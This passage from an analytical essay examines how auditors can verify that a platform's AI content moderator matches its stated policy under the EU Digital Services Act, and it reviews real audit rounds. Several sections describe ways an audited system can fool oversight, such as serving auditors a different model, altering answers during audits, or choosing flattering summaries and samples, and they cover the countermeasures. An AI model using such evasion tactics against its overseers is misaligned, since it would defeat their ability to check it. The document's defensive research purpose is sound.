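Harassment logs contain a lot of personal data. Ela's post includes a phone number, and other posts reveal illnesses, religion or where someone lives. This affects how an auditor gets access but does not justify refusing it, since Article 5(2) expressly includes personal data. For vetted researchers, the 2025 regulation treats the platform's duty to share as a legal basis under EU data protection law. The regulator can require these researchers to work in a secure environment, where they analyze the posts on a controlled system and cannot take copies away. Tavla could offer its auditor the same arrangement. Blacking out every name and number would be worse, because line 3 is about those details.

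Trade secrets give a platform even less room to refuse an auditor. Article 37 of the DSA requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential, but not in a way that harms the audit. Tavla can therefore keep its prompt out of the published report but not from the auditor. A platform has a little more protection against a vetted researcher. It has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend a request that would seriously endanger security or confidential information, and it must propose an alternative. The European Commission says in recital 21 that commercial interests can affect how a platform provides data but do not automatically justify a refusal.

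Deleted posts are a harder problem because no legal right can bring them back. Bekavac and Palmieri found that 18–23% of TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often for breaking the platform's terms, and that the rate was about twice as high for political content. A hired auditor can see removed posts only if the platform has kept them. If Tavla erased them after 90 days, an auditor who started work in October would find none from before July. The decisions might still be in the log, but she couldn't apply line 5 to a post she couldn't read. The simplest remedy is for her to draw a random sample every month and have Tavla preserve those posts securely until the audit ends. The Commission, but not an auditor, can order a platform to retain documents under Article 72.

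The last obstacle arises when the moderator runs on another company's model. Tavla has the prompt and the log, but the supplier has the weights and perhaps the only full record of updates. Under Recital 13, a platform should help its auditor obtain relevant data from such suppliers. That duty falls on Tavla, so the auditor may not get the supplier's records if Tavla's contract gives it no right to them. A good contract would fix the model version, require notice of changes and keep old versions available until the audit is over. If the supplier has already retired the model Tavla used until June, the auditor can still check the summary against old decisions but can no longer run paired tests on the model that made them.

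### Is it the same model?

A test copy is useful only if it matches the moderator users face. Supplying the wrong copy would count as a misstatement, even if Tavla did it by accident. Several techniques can reveal a mismatch, and their costs vary widely.

The easiest test is to replay old decisions. The auditor picks 2,000 posts from the log, submits them to the copy of the moderator, and counts how many decisions differ from the log. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so she submits each post twice. If the copy's two runs differ on 1% of posts but its decisions differ from the log on 6%, random variation alone doesn't explain the gap. The posts should include borderline ones, since almost any two moderators will agree on an obviously harmless post. Agreement on these posts doesn't rule out differences on others.

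Statistical tests can compare models more closely. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from commercial services with text from the original versions of the Llama models they claimed to run. Of 31 services, 11 produced measurably different output. The test needs only queries and a trusted reference copy of the model. A moderator that returns only "keep" or "remove" reveals much less per query than one that writes text, so the auditor would need many more queries or access to the model's scores.

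A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Whenever Tavla updates its weights or prompt, it could compute hashes of both and send them to the auditor immediately, which takes almost no work. When she later receives the test copy, she can confirm that its files are the ones Tavla registered in June. But she could not tell from the hashes whether Tavla was running a different model from the one it registered.

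Special hardware can narrow that gap. Some processors can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement of which software they loaded, a process called attestation. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that the protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. However, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chips. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers with physical access to servers extracted secret attestation keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. A platform that owns its servers has that physical access. Attestation also covers only the machines that provide it, so she would need to confirm that all of Tavla's posts pass through them.

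The strongest mathematical guarantee comes from a zero-knowledge proof. The platform first publishes a code that commits it to particular weights. For a given post, it then generates a proof that those weights produced the recorded output, and the auditor can verify the proof without seeing the weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proof times of up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. If each proof occupied one graphics processor for that long, proving the million decisions Tavla's moderator makes in a month would require about 340 processors running around the clock.

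Tavla would only have to prove a sample of its decisions. If the auditor chose 300 at random after Tavla had committed to its weights and recorded the outputs, the proofs would take 75 hours on a single processor. Tavla could not know in advance which decisions she would pick, so she would probably catch it if it had used a different model for more than about 1% of all decisions. Proofs for larger models take longer, and if a supplier held the weights, it would have to cooperate.

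Even a perfect proof covers only the language model. If Tavla's old classifier removes Ela's post before the model receives it, the model produces no output to prove. For most audits, replayed decisions, registered hashes and a few harmless test posts on the live system probably give the most assurance for the effort. Attestation or zero-knowledge proofs make sense when the auditor has reason to think Tavla would deliberately show her a different moderator from the one it runs.

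## Can a summary be made to mislead?

A platform has good reasons to want a flattering summary. One negative conclusion makes Tavla's whole audit opinion negative, and rewording a summary costs far less than fixing the moderator in 24 languages. But a summary can also mislead without anyone at Tavla intending it.

| How the summary misleads | Example at Tavla | Does it take intent? |
|---|---|---|
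| Someone picks a flattering summary from several that fit equally well | Staff extract ten policies and send the auditor the one that makes the moderator look fairest | Usually, although wishful thinking can be enough |
| The sample is favorable | Staff test line 5 only on posts that open with a condemnation | No |
| The tested system differs from the deployed one | The test copy still has last year's prompt | No, unless the platform treats the auditor's posts differently from everyone else's |
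| A true summary has gone stale | The summary dates from March and the model from June | No |

The auditor has to look for all four, since an honest mistake in what Tavla gives her is also a misstatement. Intent matters for fines, and it also makes a misstatement harder to find, because a platform that wants to mislead can adapt to the auditor's checks.

### A flattering choice

Several policies can fit the same decisions, so whoever writes the summary has some choice. Suppose Tavla's moderator handles 1,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Maltese. Staff have two draft summaries, each wrong about 50 of the 2,000 posts:

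| | Removals in English | Removals in Maltese | Gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator's decisions | 100 | 200 | 10 points | |
| Draft A | 100 | 200 | 10 points | 97.5% |
| Draft B | 100 | 150 | 5 points | 97.5% |

Draft A makes 20 mistakes in English and 30 in Maltese, but they cancel out. Draft B misses 50 removals, all in Maltese, so the moderator looks half as uneven as it is. Both drafts contain 50 mistakes, so the auditor can't use overall fidelity to choose between them.

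In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed that software can find summaries like draft B. They trained one model to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, and another to predict whether offenders in Florida would reoffend. Their software then searched for short, readable rule lists that imitated each model but treated men and women, or racial groups, more equally. From the lists that at least halved the gap between groups, they chose the one that imitated the model most closely.

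| Data | Gap in the model's decisions | Gap in the rule list's | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

A separate tool ranked sex as the second most important attribute in the income model, but as the least important in the rule list that supposedly explained it.

A careful auditor would reject the second list, which is wrong on a quarter of the decisions. The first list is more worrying, although neither experiment involved moderation.

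Testing a summary on fresh posts may not reveal that it is misleading. The test shows whether the summary is faithful, and draft B could well be just as faithful next month. In the 2019 experiments, the rule lists matched the models slightly less well on people outside the group they had been fitted to. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that flattering explanations could still work for people outside that group, and even for other models.

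Checking fidelity in each language works better here. Draft A scores 98% in English and 97% in Maltese, while draft B scores 100% and 95%. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this kind of check, but warns that an imperfect summary will inevitably show some difference between groups and that no method eliminates the risk. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues also propose measuring how much fairness varies among high-fidelity explanations. An auditor could extract several policies herself. If the gap ranges from 5 to 11 points across them and is 5 in Tavla's summary, she should ask how Tavla chose that summary.

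She can avoid much of the problem by counting removals in the decision log, which records both the 100 and the 200, instead of looking for removal rates in a summary. The counts don't explain the gap, though. Maltese users may have posted more abuse that month, so people who read Maltese still have to judge the posts.

### Why one explanation proves little

Users are in a weaker position than auditors because they usually see only their own case. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an automated system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin color but gives another reason, such as their white shoes. Someone who is turned away can check that their own shoes are white, but not whether other people in white shoes got in. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can rule out such a lie from a single explanation, because some acceptable rule will always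 fit a single decision.

In the same way, Marta's neighbor can't tell from his statement of reasons whether Tavla keeps similar posts by other people.

Exposing the bouncer means finding two people he treats differently even though they are alike in every legitimate respect. Le Merrer and Trédan looked for such contradictions in 30 small neural networks that rated German loan applicants. When they replaced an applicant's age, employment, foreign status, and sex and personal status with someone else's, the rating changed in 4.25% of cases. Replacing only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%. They estimated that a user would need 160 to 2,555 test pairs, depending on the attribute, to be nearly certain of finding a contradiction.

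A platform can block an account that sends many queries, as Twitch did with the researchers who tested its chat filter. An auditor with a test copy of the moderator can easily run thousands of pairs. But if she finds no contradictions, she has only shown that they are rare among pairs like the ones she tried.

### A sample that happens to look good

Tavla's moderator made 24,000 decisions last year on posts quoting abuse, and removed 8,600 of the 9,000 posts that did not open with a condemnation. If staff test line 5 on 300 posts that open with a condemnation, they may find no mistakes. A random sample of 300 from all 24,000 decisions would contain more than 100 that line 5 is wrong about.

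*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies a company that discloses only a sample of its data, chosen to improve its fairness score. The audit the paper describes therefore includes a party with access to the full data, who can check whether the sample is representative.

A sample can also become favorable by accident. If Tavla erases removed posts after 90 days, its archive will mostly contain posts the moderator kept. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports a similar bias toward surviving posts in the data researchers get through official interfaces.

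The safeguard is for the auditor to choose the sample herself, as the audit regulation requires. But she draws it from a list that Tavla gives her, which may be incomplete. She can check for missing restrictions by comparing the list with the public database of statements of reasons and with the notices that users received. There are no such records for posts the moderator left up, so she might submit some harmless posts through ordinary accounts and check that they appear in the log.

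Even a sample that outsiders choose can be too favorable if the platform can predict it. A Reuters investigation published in Carrier Management (2025) reports that Meta feared Japan would make it verify every advertiser. Regulators were using searches of Meta's public Ad Library as a simple test for scam ads, so Meta's staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used to find them. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, until the searches found none for four days in a row. Japan did not impose the requirement, and Meta made the tactic part of a "general global playbook" for other countries.

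Meta replied that this is not misleading, because the deleted ads also disappear from its platforms. The deletions did protect some users. But anyone who treated those search results as representative of all Meta's ads would have been too optimistic, because staff had deleted ads from the part regulators were likely to see.

### A different moderator for the auditor

A platform may change its model after the audit or alter its answers during it, and researchers have studied both cases.

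*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that replaces its model after an audit but keeps the same answers on every case the auditor tested, so repeating the tests would not reveal the change. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing test cases gives a better guarantee than random sampling. An auditor of a large language model therefore probably loses little by using a simple random sample.

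The bad news is how little any sample can guarantee about the replacement. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated a minimum for how much more unequal a platform could make its decisions after the audit:

possible increase in the gap ≥ (N − B) ÷ size of the larger group

Here N is the number of decisions the platform could reverse to widen the gap, and B is the number the auditor checks. Suppose two groups on Tavla each write 5,000 posts, and the moderator removes the same share of each. Then N is 5,000. If the auditor checks 300 posts, a replacement model could match all 300 results and still widen the gap by 94 percentage points. If she checks 2,500, it could still widen the gap by 50 points.

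Real platforms are unlikely to want the most unequal moderator possible, and Verma and colleagues found smaller gaps in their experiments with ordinary models. The formula is better read as a limit on what an auditor can guarantee about the future. It matters less for the year under audit, because the auditor can draw her sample from decisions the moderator has already made.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines platforms that alter their answers to auditors. For example, a social media platform could use a more lenient moderator during an audit and then return to a stricter, possibly biased one. Platforms have time to prepare because auditors usually have to announce themselves.

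Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor collect her own test cases and establish the right answers beforehand. If the platform alters its answers to look fair, some of them will probably become wrong, so she can compare its error rate with what she would expect from an honest system. But she has to keep her test cases secret. The researchers prove that a platform that knows what she expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest.

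They tested the idea on US employment data and photographs of celebrities. Altered answers could hide gaps of 10–20 percentage points between groups. As they increased the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a platform could hide fell to zero when the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. In the other tests, a platform could still hide part of the gap however many cases the auditor used.

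The difference comes from how hard the task is. Good models rarely give different answers about a smile, so a few extra mistakes stand out. On Tavla, the method would probably work well for home addresses (line 3) and badly for sarcastic insults (line 2), where even an honest moderator makes many mistakes. Tavla receives the auditor's report, so if the report reveals the test posts, she needs new ones every year.

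Another approach is to hide which answers the auditor reads. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, point out that in an audit of 400 cases, split evenly between two groups, altering two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. In their protocol, the platform labels a much larger set of cases, and the auditor reads some of the labels using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that keeps the platform from learning which ones she read. A dishonest platform so has to alter many more answers, and the auditor can catch it with a few items whose true answers she already knows.

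This often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the results varied widely. With 50 check items, the chance rose from 68% to 90% for racial gaps in data on reoffending, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for gaps between languages in tweets labeled for hate speech. The smallest language group made up just 8% of those tweets, and the gap was less than half a point, so a platform could have hidden it by changing very few answers. These probabilities come from formulas applied to the data, not from trials on a real platform. Still, they suggest that manipulation is hardest to detect in the smaller languages, where an auditor is also likely to have the fewest posts.

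I think comparing a behavioral summary with real decisions is a better check than either of the other two methods, because Tavla's moderator made those decisions before anyone knew which ones the auditor would pick.

The log doesn't show how the moderator would treat posts that nobody has written yet. To find that out, the auditor needs a test copy that matches the live system.

### A summary that used to be true

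Suppose Tavla's summary matches 95% of decisions when staff test it in March. In June the company replaces the model, and the match falls to 85%. If the number of decisions is the same every month, the summary matches about 89% of decisions over the year, although the 95% in Tavla's files was correct when staff recorded it.

A platform can't freeze its moderator for a year while spammers and harassers change their methods, so it can't rely on the most direct safeguard, which is to fix the model version. It can at least retest the summary after every change to the model. But users also invent new insults, so a summary can become less accurate even if the model stays the same. A monthly random sample would catch the effects of changes in both the model and users' language.

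### Do penalties help?

Article 37 of the DSA forbids platforms from undermining their own audits, and the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for intentional or negligent violations. If Tavla's turnover is €500 million, the maximum fine is €30 million. How much this deters Tavla depends on its chance of getting caught. With a 90% chance, the expected fine is at most €27 million, but with a 2.8% chance it is at most €840,000, which may be less than the cost of repairing the moderator. Penalties therefore work best alongside the technical checks. They also do little about honest mistakes, such as a summary that became outdated because a supplier updated its model without telling Tavla.

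Most of this research assumes that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that acts through a colluding auditor. It proposes using several auditors who report over many rounds, so that the honest ones can check each new report against earlier ones. A DSA audit may involve only one firm, which the platform chooses and pays. The Commission can provide some of the same protection by repeating a few of the firm's tests.

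### Can an accurate summary help rule-breakers?

A detailed summary may also tell people how to avoid removal. Le Merrer and Trédan mention this as one reason a company might hide what its decisions depend on. The risk is greater for an extracted policy than for a documented one, because the extracted policy can reveal the moderator's mistakes as well as its rules. For example, a harasser would find "The filter mostly reacts to slurs" much more useful than "We remove hateful messages."

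Rule-breakers do adapt. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* describes scam ads that pass as ordinary marketing to get through Meta's moderation. But this is weak evidence against publishing summaries, since scammers can also learn by posting ads and seeing which ones survive. It is uncertain how much a published summary would add to what they already know.

Secrecy also disadvantages honest users, who get less practice with the moderator. Someone who harasses people every week has many chances to learn what it misses. Ela may report a threat only once in her life, and she would have wanted to know that her post needed a condemnation in its first sentence. If Tavla published that condition, Ela could keep her post up, but a harasser could also add a few disapproving words to a threat. Tavla would do better to repair the moderator than to choose between publishing the condition and keeping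 it secret.

Until it does, a reasonable compromise is to publish what the moderator removes and keeps, including the exceptions, and to withhold exact cut-offs, word lists and weaknesses that staff are still fixing. Ordinary users rarely need a cut-off score to decide what to post, but it would be very useful to someone trying to stay just below it.

### What the public version can leave out

Under Article 42(5) of the DSA, a very large platform may remove confidential information from its published risk, mitigation and audit reports, along with anything that might seriously weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users. Regulators still get the complete reports and the reasons for each removal. Under the European Commission's audit regulation, the auditor also analyzes the confidential parts of the risk and mitigation reports where necessary.

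Tavla could therefore black out the exact cut-off of its old classifier, arguing that harassers would use it to hurt people. It would have a much weaker case for removing line 5, which tells victims that they may quote the abuse they receive. It could not use Article 42(5) to hide that its moderator works badly in Maltese, because accuracy by language belongs in the transparency report, which the exception doesn't cover.

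The platform initially decides what to remove, and the article doesn't require it to wait for approval. Readers other than regulators don't receive the reasons, so they can't easily tell a security precaution from an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Tavla could help by marking each gap and stating the ground for it.

The auditor may also have signed her opinion before anyone decides what to black out. If the public version of the summary then omits the exceptions, Tavla's users won't be able to tell, although the Commission will.

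## What have audits and transparency data shown so far?

After three rounds of DSA audits, no auditor appears to have published a test of a behavioral summary against an AI moderator's decisions. The reports do show how auditors treated platforms' other descriptions of themselves. Some were wrong, and auditors often discovered this only by examining material the platform had not written for them.

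### Three rounds of audits

The first audit reports came out at the end of 2024 and covered 19 platforms and search engines. By Albert's count, three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of them. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the big accounting firms. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

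The second round followed in late 2025, with 23 reports. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 19 negative overall opinions. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, an adult live-video site, received the only fully positive one. EY gave no overall opinion on Meta's two services, Facebook and Instagram. One failed duty makes the whole opinion negative, so the results for individual duties are more informative. Between the two rounds, negative conclusions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6%, and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

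KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, so it has an interest in showing steady improvement, but the reports are public and anyone can repeat the count. A bigger problem is that the percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since the positive, mixed and negative shares add up to 100% in both years. If an auditor checks 50 duties and finds 5 breaches, the negative share is 10%. If the next year's auditor reaches no conclusion on those 5 and approves the other 45, the negative share falls to zero even though the platform has changed nothing.

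The group of platforms also changed, since four of the 23 had never been audited before. Individual platforms' results changed a lot in a year too. For example, Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Negative conclusions on transparency reports under Article 15(1) fell from 31% to 22%, and auditors named specific gaps that platforms had closed or left open. But on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to tell people what it decided about the content they reported, negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43%.

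Some documents from the third round were not yet out on 1 December 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir, so it is too early for a full count. This round also covers the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, for the services that signed it, and the new rules on data for researchers.

In 2026, Pornhub's auditor, FTI, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, which shows that an auditor can challenge a platform's reasoning as well as its paperwork.

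The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors probably help auditors. Under them, a user's own statement of age is not sufficient, and most companies now compare their processes with the guidelines. Auditors have no similar text on how closely a moderator must follow its written policy.

### Duties that auditors left out

In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received disclaimers of opinion on their risk duties because the Commission was investigating them. Auditors also issued disclaimers on other duties. Holznagel lists 14 duties on which EY reached no conclusion for Facebook, including the description of moderation tools in the terms, statements of reasons and the risk assessment. These three are among the duties a behavioral summary could help with most.

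EY argued that it could not know enough to judge, because the Commission might hold evidence EY had not seen. This argument follows guidance from the European Contact Group, an association whose members include the accounting firms EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO.

Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for skipping the audit work. Confidentiality would justify redacting part of a published report, but it would not justify leaving the work undone. A platform's refusal to cooperate might justify a gap in the audit, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. In his view, the opening of an investigation is an outside warning that should give an auditor reasonable doubts and so lead to more testing.

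Albert has the better argument, because auditors always lack some evidence that others hold, and the Commission can still reach a different result later. He also points out that if auditors stay silent through every appeal as well, a duty could go unaudited for years. The Commission had not formally objected to the practice when he wrote.

### What auditors did about automated moderation

These are KPMG's figures for the second round, for the duties that bear most directly on an AI moderator:

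| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4), fair enforcement of the terms | 74% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Article 15(1), transparency report | 43% | 30% | 22% | 4% |
| Article 34(1), assessing systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Article 35(1), reducing those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Article 42(2), extra reporting, including accuracy by language | 43% | 33% | 14% | 10% |

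Article 14(4) is the duty most closely concerned with how a moderator treats people's posts, and no platform failed it. KPMG explains that the platforms met this duty mostly through processes and controls that belong to other articles, which is weak support for that result. Tavla could have an excellent complaints process and still run a moderator that removes posts like Ela's, since many people in her position never complain.

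Platforms failed Article 15(1) much more often, perhaps partly because an auditor can find a missing number by reading the report. Showing that a moderator enforces the terms unfairly would require posts, decisions and people to judge them. Auditors criticized transparency reports that gave no accuracy or error rates for automated tools. Some platforms also didn't break accuracy down by language, which Article 42(2) requires.

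On the risk duties, auditors mostly examined procedure. For YouTube, EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasoning behind the company's risk scores. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned the criteria themselves. EY also compared the public description of YouTube's recommender system with the system's code and documentation, and found that the main parameters matched. This is one of the closest things in the reports to checking a summary, but comparing a text with code doesn't show what the system actually recommended.

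Auditors took the same approach to the extra risk assessment that Article 34 requires before platforms launch some new features. According to Albert, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal rules on when to carry one out. They did not say that any particular feature should have had one. If Tavla replaced its moderator in June without an assessment, an auditor working this way would recommend a written procedure for next time.

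EY also limited these findings by stating in its YouTube report that it gave no opinion, conclusion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may carry the biases of the people who program them. Holznagel calls this passage a white flag and found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn.

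The sentence may only mean that a positive conclusion doesn't certify the algorithms' overall quality, since EY said it had examined them as far as it needed to for evidence of compliance. That distinction between compliance and quality works for many duties, such as publishing terms in 24 languages, which a platform can do regardless of how good its algorithms are.

It does not work for Article 14(4), because when software enforces the terms, the law regulates how that software operates. A positive conclusion with this sentence attached gives the Commission no assurance that Tavla's five lines describe what its moderator does.

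### The auditor that X replaced

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its risk duties. FTI audited those duties despite the proceedings, using written statements, internal documents, interviews and public pages. The resulting 2024 report, X's *Independent Audit*, is far more critical than comparable reports.

FTI's check of Article 14(1) shows why a platform's description of itself needs checking. X stated in writing that its terms covered the tools it used for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. FTI read the terms and found no such text. It also applied eight readability measures to the terms. Most gave poor scores, but by one measure a child of 12 or 13 could follow the text, so the choice of measure matters here too. FTI rated the duty "positive with comments".

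For Article 14(4), FTI's evidence against X came from one of X's own internal policies. Under that policy, accounts with more than 25,000 followers, or with certain badges, could get exemptions or a separate review when they broke the rules. An analyst who extracted a policy from X's decisions would have found the exemption only if she had recorded each author's follower count.

FTI wrote that it could not thoroughly show that X enforced its terms diligently and objectively. Yet it concluded with reasonable assurance that X complied, and again rated the duty positive with comments, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. The procedures FTI lists for this duty include no sample of moderation decisions, so it could not say how often the exemptions changed an outcome.

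FTI found that X failed Article 15(1), partly because its transparency report had too little detail on automated tools, their accuracy and their safeguards. X also failed Article 42(2), partly because it gave no accuracy figures by language. FTI could not gather enough evidence to conclude whether X handled reports of illegal content in a timely and non-arbitrary way. It added that X's concerns about commercially or legally privileged information had limited the evidence it could collect in some areas.

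FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. One of its objections concerned X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which more borderline posts stay up but fewer people see them. X had treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk, while FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving such posts up might create risk. A behavioral summary could describe the rule perfectly without showing whether it reduces more risk than it creates.

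X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk. Albert reports that X said the Commission's investigation was still open, the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and the Commission might disagree with FTI. All of this was true, but the same reasons would excuse any platform under investigation from acting on any criticism.

For the next audit X hired BDO. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers August 2024 to June 2025 and differs from FTI's on almost every duty that matters here:

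| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | Positive with comments: nothing in the terms on algorithmic decisions | Positive: the terms link to information on moderation |
| Article 14(4) | Positive with comments: exemptions for some accounts | Positive: judged by X's own definition |
| Article 15(1) | Negative: too little on automated tools | Positive: 11 steps, none of which mentions accuracy or error rates |
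| Article 34(2) | Negative | No conclusion |
| Article 35(1) | Negative | No conclusion |

Article 14(4) requires enforcement to be diligent, objective and proportionate. X defines this as "Performed in accordance with X's policies", so any enforcement that follows X's own rules meets the definition, whatever those rules are. To assess compliance, BDO asked staff whether X met the duty and inspected X's published rules. BDO does not mention the exemptions for large accounts, and it applied no materiality threshold. For Article 14(1), it wrote that X had "partially complied" but still marked the duty as positive.

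X may have improved in the meantime, for example by adding the missing accuracy figures to its transparency report. A reader cannot tell from BDO's 11 steps whether it added them, because the steps include no check for such figures.

The DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor, and some EU audit rules force companies to change auditors periodically. X's switch from FTI to BDO therefore does not prove that it was seeking a more favorable result, though the effect was much the same. BDO reached no conclusion on ten duties under investigation, including the risk duties on which FTI had been most critical. Both overall opinions were negative, the first because FTI had found breaches and the second because BDO could not judge those ten duties. BDO wrote that its opinion would have been positive with comments without them.

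### Different tests for the same duty

Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round of audits: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. They looked at user control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data. They did not cover moderation, but auditing a moderation algorithm poses a similar problem.

The auditors tested the same duties in very different ways. To check whether users could change their recommendations, EY compared YouTube's output before and after a change of settings. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the option existed and was easy to find. KPMG took on the harder task of checking whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year, and wrote that it could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the system.

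The law also forbids ads based on profiling when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. In the Meta audits, reasonable certainty meant the user's stated age. EY reported, without giving a figure or method, that YouTube sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors tended to reach less favorable conclusions when they admitted a limit, and positive ones when they made confident claims without numbers. If this holds more widely, it gives auditors an incentive to test less. An auditor who tests Tavla's summary on posts in 24 languages will find more limits to admit than one who only reads its five lines and approves them.

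The evidence for the pattern is thin, however, because it comes from only four reports, three of them by EY. The researchers saw only the public versions, not the confidential annexes, which might well describe the audit methods in more detail. They also could not check whether the auditors had done what they reported.

KPMG's larger count supports the narrower point about inconsistency. In the second round, some auditors described how they tested each duty and others did not. Zalando's auditor never found the online shop's internal controls strong enough to rely on, so it had to test compliance more directly. No service's controls over its recommender system were mature enough to rely on alone. A platform that hopes to use its behavioral summary as a control, checked weekly against real decisions, should therefore expect an auditor to want other evidence too.

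### The auditors' defense

Auditors have reasonable excuses for some of this. The risk duties are new, and nobody has settled what a good assessment of risks to public debate looks like. DSA auditors lack the decades of standards and court rulings that financial auditors can draw on. They have to decide what "proportionate" means for a platform with tens of millions of users, and may learn two years later that the Commission disagrees. Albert suspects that the resulting fear of liability explains the disclaimers more than any missing evidence does. KPMG also sees a need for more guidance on Articles 34 and 35.

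EY dealt with the uncertainty by contract. Under its agreement with Meta, EY gives no opinions on legal interpretation, and its report leaves Meta to define ambiguous terms. The definitions became public as a result, so critics can at least dispute them. Holznagel reports that Facebook takes "timely" handling of complaints to mean 72 hours, and that it considers someone to post illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year. It responds by blocking the account for 24 hours in the country concerned.

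But the lack of benchmarks is a better excuse for not judging whether a risk is acceptable than for not measuring what a moderator does. An auditor needs no settled standard to notice that a transparency report contains no error rates, or to submit 300 posts and count the results. FTI faced the same uncertainty as its competitors and still reached conclusions, although, as Holznagel concedes, it may have had an easier task because X may have complied less than other platforms.

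### How accurate are platforms' own descriptions?

An auditor who relies on Tavla's five lines assumes that platforms describe themselves correctly. That assumption can be checked in several ways, and the results so far are not encouraging.

The simplest check is to compare two descriptions of the same thing, as Trujillo and colleagues did with the DSA Transparency Database and platforms' own transparency reports. If the two contradict each other, as Pinterest's did on automation, at least one must be wrong or use "automated" in an unusual sense. Agreement would be weaker evidence than contradiction, because a platform can copy the same mistake into both.

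Auditors have seen some of the causes inside the platforms. According to KPMG, the second round of audits found mismatches between platforms' internal data and their published reports. Some platforms monitored only part of the process that sends statements of reasons to the database, so the database received some statements twice and others not at all. Many statements also lacked information on automation. These problems weaken a check that looked promising for Tavla, in which the auditor compares each line of the summary with the reasons given to users, because a mismatch may come from errors in the statements rather than in the summary.

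The Commission knows about the problem. On 2 December 2026, 17 months after the common templates took effect, it met the largest platforms and national regulators to discuss the database and the reports. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* lists data quality, the labels for types of violation and inconsistent application of the two instruments among the topics. The participants promised to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible, but the Commission announced no new measures.

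A correct number can also mislead. TikTok reported this year that it had labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in twelve months, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this number includes all the AI-generated videos on the platform. If it includes only half of them, the labeling system has a recall of 50%, but readers couldn't tell that from the number.

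Tests provide better evidence than comparisons of documents. X told FTI that its form for reporting illegal content was accessible only from within the EU. FTI tested the form and found that it worked worldwide. The error harmed nobody, but X's staff had presumably believed what they said, and a few minutes of testing corrected the mistake.

The clearest case is a study, cited by Solarova and colleagues, of TikTok's explanations for its video recommendations. The researchers knew that the accounts in the study had never commented on anything, so any explanation based on comments had to be false. They could establish this without access to TikTok's code or a judgment about what a good recommendation is. At least 34% of the explanations were false, and the others may have been wrong in ways that are harder to detect.

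An auditor could test Tavla's summary in a similar way, starting with the claims that are easiest to prove false. According to line 3, posts that reveal a private person's phone number come down, so she could post a few hundred invented numbers in a closed test space and see whether they do. She should do this early in the audit, because she can't test a feature that no longer exists. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok's explanations had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper.

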